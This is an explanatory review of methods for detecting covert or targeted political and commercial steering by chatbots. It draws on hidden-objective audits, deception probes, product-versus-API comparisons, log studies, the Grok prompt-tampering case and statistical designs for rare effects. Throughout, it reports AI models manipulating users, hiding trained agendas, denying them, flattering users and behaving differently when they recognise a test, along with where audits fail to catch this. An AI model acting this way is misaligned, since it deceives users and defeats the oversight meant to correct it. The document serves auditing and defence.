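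Take GPT-4.1 when it knows which tactic to look for. It catches 88% of manipulative answers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 1% of 10,000 answers are manipulative, there are 100 manipulative answers and 9,900 clean ones. The judge correctly flags 88 and wrongly flags 990, so its precision is 88/1,078, or about 8%. The same judge looks very different at other levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | True flags per 10,000 answers | False flags per 10,000 answers | Precision |
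|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,400 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 880 | 900 | 49% |
| 1% | 88 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

Even if the judge caught all 100 manipulative answers at 1% prevalence, its precision would rise only to about 9%. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

For the same reason, a ranking based on balanced data can be misleading. With no tactics described, o3 had the lowest F1 score of the nine combinations in the first table of error rates. But if 1% of answers were manipulative, it would have the highest precision of the nine, at about 14%, with 48 answers flagged correctly and 297 wrongly. Whether o3 is the best judge then depends on whether an auditor would rather miss manipulation or read harmless answers.

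Requiring two judges to agree could reduce false flags. If two judges with GPT-4.1's error rates made their mistakes independently, both would flag 77% of manipulative answers and 1% of clean ones, and precision at 1% prevalence would rise to 44%. But real judges make some of the same mistakes. All three missed nearly all of the planted vagueness when they had no description of it, so a second judge would have caught almost none of what the first missed.

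With a detector that has 8% precision, human reviewers could find 88 manipulative answers by reading 1,078 answers instead of 10,000. But a regulator could not treat a single flag as evidence against a company, because eleven out of twelve flags would be wrong. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the EU's, will be difficult to enforce with current methods. Their test was relatively easy because the tactics were overt and confined to single answers.

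### Searching a model for its agenda

An investigator may not need to classify individual answers if they can establish that a model has an agenda and what it is. Marks and colleagues tried this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

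*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) says that asking the model directly about its objective never worked in the Marks study under realistic conditions. Investigators had more success with sparse autoencoders. These break down a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into features that people can often interpret. For example, one feature might respond to criticism of government.

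People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as scepticism about laws regulating AI and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, would steer opinion directly. Others included flattery and trying to make the user emotionally attached.

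The researchers planted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through fictional documents that described it. They then gave every model one of two kinds of training not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It had another model write many opening passages, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped on some models but did worse than the best text-based tools. The models that were hardest to audit had been trained on example conversations and then given stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved the success rate by more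 than 2.1 percentage points.

The planted scepticism about AI regulation is the benchmark's closest match to a political slant. On one version of that model, the agent found the agenda in one of 16 attempts through conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded eight times, because it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government and then asked about AI policy. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two text-based tools, so it did not need access to the model's internals.

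Text-based tools also uncovered targeted behaviour in one kind of model, which gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Examining the model's internal workings did not help. The agent succeeded in up to 15 of 16 attempts when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. If the landlords had trained their agenda into a model, the same tool might make it invent tenants from the city they were targeting.

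These success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the agent's instructions told it to find one. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than an agenda that develops more gradually. Lamerton and Roger found that audits not tailored to a suspect also struggled to find a narrow loyalty when the auditor did not know whom the model served.

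### Probes for political slant

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations instead of its text. In principle, it could distinguish between two answers with identical wording, which no judge of the text can do.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained a probe on a small Llama model's activations on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one, so chance is 0.5. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time.

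The probe finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to party. Tam pushed the activations along that direction while the model was writing. The model's completions of a sentence about extending public health insurance to all Americans described the policy as more equitable after a push to the left and as "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. Some altered answers included apparently invented quotations from real politicians. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports shifting models' political leanings in several languages without retraining them. A developer could use such a method to slant a chatbot without adding an instruction to its system prompt.

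However, recognising partisan text isn't enough to detect slant. Tam's probe learned to tell who had written a tweet, so it might also score a fair summary of a Republican argument as Republican. It may also miss some forms of partisanship. When Tam removed the probe's direction from the model's activations, some answers became neutral, but others still leaned to one side.

We found no published test of a slant probe on deliberate slant. Tam created slanted answers on purpose but used them to show that the direction influences what the model writes, not to measure how well the probe detects an agenda. The experiment with the model sceptical of AI regulation is closer to such a test, but it used general-purpose tools rather than a slant probe.

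A useful test would run the same slanted answer, such as one about rent control, through two models: one that picked up the slant from its training data and one that was secretly instructed to produce it. If the probe gave both the same score, it would detect deliberate steering but couldn't distinguish it from the unintended kind. If the scores differed consistently across many topics and models, the probe would be picking up information that isn't in the text.

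### Probes for deception

Researchers have done more work on probes meant to detect lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied a common way to build them, which is to give a model the same factual sentence twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. Because the sentence is identical, the probe has to learn from how the instruction changes the model's activations.

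Such probes don't carry over well from one kind of deception to another. Across ten sets of test conversations, a probe built with a generic instruction had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, which an auditor could not do in practice. On one set, in which models under pressure contradicted facts they knew, the generic probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. An auditor using probes therefore needs some idea of what kind of deception to expect, as does an auditor using LLM judges.

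Probes can also miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to deceive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector caught only 9% of such lies from the smaller of two Llama models and 2% from the larger. The study attributes this partly to how subtle the lies were. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar weakness with sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe that detects instructed deception may therefore fail on a model that has learned to deceive on its own.

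Much larger training sets seem to help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations labelled for whether they contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. They then tested a probe on identical denials of a hidden goal from two models, only one of which had the goal. The probe told the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

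This is the most promising result so far for detecting deliberate manipulation, because the probe picked up a difference in what the models represented about themselves. It would still raise many false alarms if lies were rare. If 1% of 10,000 denials were lies, the probe would catch 94 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 297 honest denials, so only 24% of its flags would be correct.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also detected lies that well-known open models tell under pressure about politically sensitive subjects. But the probes look for statements a model believes are false, and the researchers explicitly exclude misleading answers made of true statements. Every sentence in the rent-control answer is defensible, so such a probe would have no lie to detect.

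An auditor might get around this by asking the chatbot whether anyone has told it to argue against rent control. If the landlords' instruction makes it say no, it is lying, and a probe could catch the lie. A chatbot that had absorbed its slant from training data could honestly say no. But the question would not expose an agenda the model was unaware of, and an outside auditor could not probe a commercial chatbot without access to its activations.

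## Evidence from chatbots in public use

Outsiders can usually test a commercial chatbot only by sending it messages and reading the replies. Most auditors do this through the developer interface (API), which lets software query the model directly. The public uses a product built around the model, with its own system prompt and often filters, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. If one of those additions causes the slant, an audit of the bare model will miss it.

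### The model and the product

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and on the ChatGPT website. Another language model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions, in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Each scenario was run with both models in both settings, which made 56 conversations. Research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. According to OpenAI, the API versions exist so that outsiders can evaluate the models in ChatGPT.

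GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website, though the gap was smaller. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. Through the API, GPT-5's harmful behaviour outweighed its helpful behaviour about ten to one in August 2025, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

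That study was small, and its human graders agreed only moderately. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sending identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but some gaps were much wider. One benchmark presents a moral dispute and a reversed version of it to test whether the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on it through the API, so people using the website got a more sycophantic chatbot than the API test suggested. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 scored better than GPT-5.3 through the API but worse on the website.

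An auditor might try to imitate the product by adding its system prompt to API requests. When Wang and colleagues did this with publicly circulated prompts, the average gap, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The prompts may have been out of date, and the companies don't confirm that the website and the API run exactly the same model. Neither study tested the effect of memory.

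Companies sometimes respond to poor audit results by citing differences between a chatbot's developer and web interfaces. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots before the US midterms. A third of Claude's October answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

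### Testing from inside people's own accounts

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University avoided that dispute by testing ChatGPT in voters' own accounts. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, the last days before the midterms, the project recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent election questions through each participant's account and recorded the replies. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or a local rally. Others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most.

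The extension sent each question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). The judges were not shown the memory setting.

The researchers repeated each question because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Suppose a Democrat's two answers without memory score 0 and +1. Memory played no part in that one-point difference, so it measures random variation. Her two answers with memory both score −1. Each is one point away from one of the answers without memory and two points away from the other, or 1.5 on average. Two simple calculations then separate the effect of memory from chance:

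excess difference = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5

shift towards her party = average without memory − average with memory = 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5

For a Republican, the second subtraction runs the other way round.

Across the participants, the excess difference was 0.12 standard deviations (*p* < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. The project describes this as extra partisan slant in personalised answers, but it shows only that memory changed how the answers leaned. The difference would also rise if memory just made the answers more erratic. With memory on, answers also moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own side (*p* < 0.05), which extra randomness alone would not be expected to produce.

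A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points. The same average could result from every answer moving imperceptibly or from about one answer in twelve moving by a whole point. The second pattern would matter much more to someone looking for targeted steering.

The judges identified an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so an auditor who counted endorsements would have found almost no sign of the slant. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. That low rate may not hold for other chatbots or wordings, since McQue reported that chatbots were recommending candidates.

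These results are preliminary, and the Algorithms+Elections Project warns that its numbers may change. Its description of the answers seems to have changed already. According to a summary published on 10 November, the project had found differences in structure, for example in citing government websites, but the version of 18 November reports no substantial differences in sources or tone. The participants were also people willing to install the extension, and they could hide parts of an answer before sharing it.

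### From personalisation to targeting

The Princeton design should transfer to targeted manipulation better than an ordinary audit, because real accounts contain the details a principal would use to choose its targets. A tenant's earlier conversations may show where she lives and that her rent has just gone up. An auditor who invents user profiles has to guess which of those details matter. Users may not know either. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which chatbots had created 96% of their stored memories without a user asking.

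Switching memory on and off reveals only the steering that depends on memory. The Princeton researchers note that even with memory off, a model can often access a user's name, general location and usage data. If the landlords' chatbot identified tenants by location, it would slant their answers under both settings, so comparing the two would not reveal the slant. An auditor would have to ask the same questions from accounts inside and outside the targeted city to find it.

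The comparison also doesn't show whether anyone meant ChatGPT's answers to tilt. A model trained on users' approval may learn to give answers that fit their politics. The model may also have stored in memory that a user worries about abortion rights or illegal immigration, and an answer that starts with her main concern will often favour her party. Or a company could have instructed the model to please partisans. Any of these would move answers towards the user's side.

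The direction of a political bias can still make some explanations less likely. Sycophancy would not explain answers that moved both Democrats and Republicans towards one party, or that moved only undecided voters in one state. The Princeton team's finding that answers followed the user's own politics looks more like sycophancy than a campaign for either party. Columbia Journalism Review reports a similar pattern from a study of 38 people, in which chatbots tailored a news update to the user's political perspective.

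### What conversation logs show

Developers can examine real conversations on a far larger scale, as OpenAI did to estimate how often ChatGPT's answers are politically biased. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript rarely shows a person's values or later actions, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment.

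A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret at having sent a message Claude drafted. Software grouped summaries of the conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

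The rates below come from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| What may be distorted | A severe case | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
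| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on one of the scales, compared with about 5% of those on society and culture and below 1% of those on software development.

Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human labels, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would also be within one level of every human rating except severe. The severe rates are so low that a false positive rate of 0.08% could account for every severe rating on the belief scale. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

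The belief scale counts biased information as moderate, so it could catch a lopsided answer on rent control if Opus recognised the bias. The other two scales depend mainly on users handing over their judgment. Anthropic says the users in these conversations "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask Claude for verdicts and scripts and usually accept them. A covert campaign would also target people who had asked only for information. The study's low rates are therefore weak evidence that deliberate manipulation is rare.

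Logs also don't show the most important outcome, which is whether the user's beliefs changed. If the tenant reads the answer, turns against rent control and closes the window, her transcript looks the same as an unconvinced tenant's. Only an experiment that measured their beliefs would show the difference. Sharma and colleagues could detect actual harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Most users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs continued to believe them.

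User ratings don't supply the missing evidence. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Anthropic suggests interviews, analysis across several conversations and randomised trials as next steps.

Outside researchers have little access to chatbot conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of this data and that public collections lean towards casual use. In 2026 the company let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received tallies and descriptions of groups of similar conversations (Anthropic, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026).

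To protect privacy, the system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. This rule could remove evidence of a campaign aimed at a few hundred tenants. The samples also excluded business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API, so they would not have included the landlords' chatbot.

The wording of a question can produce false findings. If researchers ask Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one, however small, so Anthropic advises them to include an option for "nothing notable". Investigators searching logs for manipulation need to include the same option, or ordinary persuasion will fill their results.

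### Cases in which someone ordered the slant

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed genocide of white South Africans in reply to unrelated posts on X. One of these posts was a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The replies continued for a few hours. xAI then said that someone had altered the system prompt of Grok's reply bot without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

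Users exposed the steering because it was clumsy, and the company's account then confirmed that Grok had been given an instruction. Grok's answers about itself were useless as evidence, because an auditor who relied on them could have reached either conclusion. It told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to a news report carried by SpaceDaily, but it told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas, according to eWeek.

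A routine slant audit would probably have missed the change. If it lasted six hours, a daily audit run at a random time had a one-in-four chance of overlapping with it, and a weekly audit had less than a 4% chance. Few audits run even daily, though MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes one that queried 12 models nearly every day during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The altered prompt also belonged to the bot that replies on X, so an auditor using the API might have seen nothing even while the change was live. An auditor who did query the bot in time would easily have noticed that something was wrong.

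An earlier change to Grok was narrower. In February 2025, users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI blamed an unauthorised change that time too. A left-right audit could easily have missed this instruction because it affected only certain questions about two men. A paired-prompt audit could have caught it, but only if the auditor had thought to test those two names.

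xAI later published Grok's system prompts. Published instructions are what allowed researchers to trace the slant of X's "Explain this post" feature to a single guideline. Publication is less help against someone who bypasses the company's procedures, since an unauthorised instruction may never appear in the published version.

In China, the law provides part of the evidence of intent. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers of public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines state power. The effects became widely visible in January 2025, when people outside China tried the Chinese company DeepSeek's app. It refused to answer questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and sometimes started answering a question on a sensitive subject, then deleted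 the answer. The deletions suggested a filter in the app, which people running the downloadable model on their own computers would not encounter.

An audit built on American party platforms would find little of this slant. *IssueBench* detected Qwen's unusual answers because its topics came from users' messages, which happened to mention Chinese politics. Even in this case, the law doesn't establish where the slant came from. If Qwen learned it from texts that censors had already filtered, the state shaped the answers without anyone at Alibaba having to give an instruction.

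All of these cases involved either conspicuous behaviour or a public rule. They are a poor guide to how often companies or states covertly steer chatbots, because a subtle instruction that affected a few hundred people would be much less likely to be documented.

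## Statistical designs for rare and targeted steering

Most measurements of unintended steering assume that the prompts and people in the test resemble those outside it, and that the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Both assumptions are reasonable for a slant that comes from skewed training text, because nothing would confine it to a narrow group, such as tenants in one city, or make it disappear during an audit.

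Someone who steers people on purpose can target only a few tenants, which violates the first assumption, and can have the chatbot answer auditors differently, which violates the second. A bigger sample helps only against targeting.

Targeting can arise in training without anyone planning it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. The model learned to recognise these users from hints that they were gullible or dependent on it, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The study's manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

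### How targeting dilutes an effect

Suppose an auditor randomly assigns people to discuss rent control with either the landlords' chatbot or a neutral one. The experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For that, the effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error, a rule that Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also uses for comparing versions of a model. With *n* people in each group and opinions measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/*n*). An effect of *d* standard deviations therefore requires

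*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16/*d*²

people per group. For *d* = 0.2, roughly the effect of the slanted writing assistants in the 2023 experiment, that is 400.

Now suppose the chatbot has the same effect on one participant in 20 and none on the others. The average effect falls to 0.01, and the experiment needs 16/0.01² = 160,000 people per group. If *q* is the share of people the chatbot steers, the experiment needs 16/(*qd*)² people per group, so halving that share quadruples the number of participants. If the auditor also recorded opinions beforehand, and first and second answers correlated at 0.8, the experiment would still need about 58,000 people per group, whereas DeliberationBench had 4,088 participants in total.

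An experiment with 1,500 people per group can detect an average effect of about 0.1 standard deviations. If the chatbot steered only one in twenty people, it would have to move them by two standard deviations for the experiment to detect it, about ten times the effect of the writing assistants.

The auditor's task is much easier if she knows whom to look for, because she again needs only 400 people per group, all from the targeted district. To find them in a general sample, she would have to screen about 8,000 people per group, but most would only have to say where they live.

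The same arithmetic applies to a model's answers, which cost far less to collect. If an instruction shifts a judge's score by a full standard deviation but affects only one prompt in 20, the auditor needs 6,400 answers from each of the two chatbots. She can therefore look for targeted steering in the answers first and recruit people only to test whether those answers change minds.

### Searching for the affected group

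The auditor usually won't know who the target is. Suppose she suspects that the landlords have targeted one of a city's 20 equally large districts. If she tests each district separately at the 5% level, a chatbot that steers no one will produce one false alarm on average and has a 64% chance of producing at least one.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each district. At that threshold she needs about 750 people per district in each group instead of 400, or 15,000 per group across the city. That is nearly twice the number she would screen if she knew which district to test, but less than a tenth of the 160,000 she would need to detect the effect in the citywide average.

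This approach needs fewer participants only if people are divided in the right way. If the landlords target tenants whose rent has just gone up, wherever they live, every district contains a similar small share of them, so comparing districts doesn't help. Covering more possibilities takes many more participants, mainly because each subgroup needs its own. With 500 combinations of state and age group, the correction for multiple comparisons raises the requirement to about 1,100 people per subgroup, or 560,000 per group.

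She could also test every district once, then retest the flagged ones with new participants. If she tests 400 people per district in each group without correcting for multiple tests, the first round has an 80% chance of flagging the targeted district and will also flag about one clean district. Both rounds together take about 8,700 people per group. If the chatbot is clean, the chance of a confirmed false alarm is only about 1 in 20. But the targeted district has only a 64% chance of being flagged in both rounds.

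Kaplan's study shows why the second round needs fresh data. He trained small models on subtly harmful medical advice to see whether their behaviour changed elsewhere. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the model had become about 18 percentage points less likely to turn down power or resources it did not need. When Kaplan tested this behaviour with new questions, the estimated drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers retest the largest result, since luck probably helped make it large.

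Finding a significant effect in one district but not elsewhere doesn't prove that the chatbot treats tenants in the district differently, because the effect elsewhere may have fallen just short of significance. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends testing the difference between the effects. *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* cites an estimate that such a test needs about four times as many people as a test for an overall effect of the same size. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the auditor would need about 800 tenants from the district and 800 from elsewhere in each group. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that medical trials are rarely large enough for this, so finding no difference can give "a false sense of consistency".

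### How much a clean result rules out

An auditor who finds no steering can calculate how common it might still be. If a share *p* of answers is manipulative, the probability that *n* independent tests contain none of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no case in 3,000 tests, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact requirement for that rate as 2,995 tests. To rule out a rate of 0.01%, she would need about 30,000.

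A chatbot that steered users in 0.1% of its conversations would probably pass a test with several hundred prompts, but at a million conversations a day it would steer users in a thousand of them. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while widely used models answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

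The 3,000 tests also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor used 300 questions, each worded in ten ways. Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than answers to different ones. Statisticians approximate the loss by dividing the number of tests by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and the 3,000 tests are worth about 1,600. If the steering depends entirely on which question she asks, ρ is 1 and they are worth only 300, which raises the upper limit from 0.1% to 1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

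The limit also applies only to steering that the detector would catch. If a judge misses half of all manipulative answers, the limit has to be doubled. In practice, "no cases" usually means that someone has read every flagged answer and dismissed it.

Above all, the tests must resemble real use. If 150 of the 3,000 prompts come from the targeted district, the upper limit for that district is 2%, not 0.1%. If none do, the audit sets no limit there. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the collections' prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The collections' designers meant them to imitate attackers, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about what ordinary users see.

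Jones and colleagues developed a way to predict behaviour too rare to appear in a small test. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a bad answer, however small, and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. In forecasts about misuse, their predictions of the risk among 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. It would probably fail if a model were instructed to steer only one district's tenants, because prompts from everyone else would show no trend to extrapolate.

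A skilled investigation can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In an example from Kaur, an investigator would catch 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flag about 10% of acceptable ones. If such an investigator finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If unsafe models misbehave on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts with no misbehavior to provide the same evidence. To measure both of the investigator's rates, researchers need clean models as well as models with a planted agenda.

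### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations fail if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Its answers are then not independent, because a single decision to behave well determines all of them, so thousands more would add little evidence.

In pre-release tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found signs that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal workings to see whether it acted on its awareness of being tested, as well as whether it noticed the test. In 43% of transcripts, a judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects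 that the company says little about how far these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The ability to recognize tests is widespread among language models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in the activations of all six models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7. Evidence on whether this ability affects behavior is mixed. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

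An auditor can check for concealment by varying how much her prompts look like a test. Kaplan had two language models rate how much each of his questions looked like a test, and the most test-like questions showed as much change in behaviour as the others. This is some evidence against concealment, but all of his questions were recognisable as tests to some degree. Messages copied from real conversations and sent through real accounts, as in the Princeton study of ChatGPT, would make a better comparison.

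A product setting can also hide a change. One of Kaplan's models, trained on data that was three-quarters harmful, seemed unaffected when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, it was 30 percentage points less likely to turn down power or resources it did not need. Its written reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers, so the model does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions. An audit that used only one setting could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

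### Comparison with an earlier version

If an auditor finds that a chatbot is slanted against rent control, she can ask its previous version the same questions. If that version was balanced, the wording of the questions and the evidence about rent control can't explain the change, because they are the same for both. The judge's biases can't explain it either, as long as they affect both versions equally.

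Chance is another possible explanation. Kaplan measured it by having every version answer every question twice and comparing the two sets of answers. On the questions about power and resources, 2 of 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, which is the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

Ordinary retraining is still a possible innocent explanation. The new version may have learned from more recent articles, and even training on an unrelated subject can alter a model's behaviour. To separate these effects, Kaplan compared the model trained on harmful medical advice with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions. A developer could make a similar comparison by retraining a chatbot with and without the suspect data, but an outsider could not.

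The comparison also misses an agenda that both versions share. If it finds no difference, the auditor should report how large a change she could have missed. In Kaplan's tests, the smallest reliably detectable change ranged from 2.5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. Companies can update a model without changing its name, so she may have to rely on answers she saved earlier. If the chatbot searches the web, those answers will reflect older news as well as an older model.

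### Swapping who benefits

If an auditor swaps the names of two insurers in otherwise identical prompts, the facts of the customer's case can't explain a difference in the model's answers, but the insurers' reputations still could. To control for reputation, she can make the same swap from accounts inside and outside the group she thinks is the target and compare the results.

Suppose the chatbot favours insurer A by 1.1 points in one district and by 0.3 points elsewhere. Insurer A's general reputation may explain the 0.3 points but not the extra 0.8. That extra could still arise because insurer A offers better service in that district, or because the chatbot has learned that people there already like it.

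Swapping beneficiaries can also help distinguish a principal's agenda from the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues observed. Their model told vulnerable users what they wanted to hear because that earned it good ratings. If a chatbot keeps recommending insurer A to people who say they would prefer another insurer, training for approval is a less likely explanation. But the chatbot could still have learned a preference for A from its training data.

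### Unrelated topics as negative controls

Epidemiologists use negative controls to check whether bias could have produced a result. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the suspected cause must have no effect on the control, and the control must be open to the same biases as the result.

For the landlords' chatbot, a cap on taxi fares might serve as the control. The landlords have little interest in taxi fares, but a model with a general bias against price controls would argue against a fare cap as well as rent control. If the chatbot argues equally against both, a general bias is the likelier explanation. If it argues only against rent control, that explanation is less likely. A question about favourite trees would be useless as a control, because a bias against price controls wouldn't affect the answer. The conversations about travel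 in DeliberationBench played a similar role.

A bias specific to rent control remains possible, for instance because economists have written so much against it. The negative control can also mislead. *Negative controls*, an article about the method's pitfalls, points out that two opposing biases can cancel and make a biased comparison look unbiased. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as no effect.

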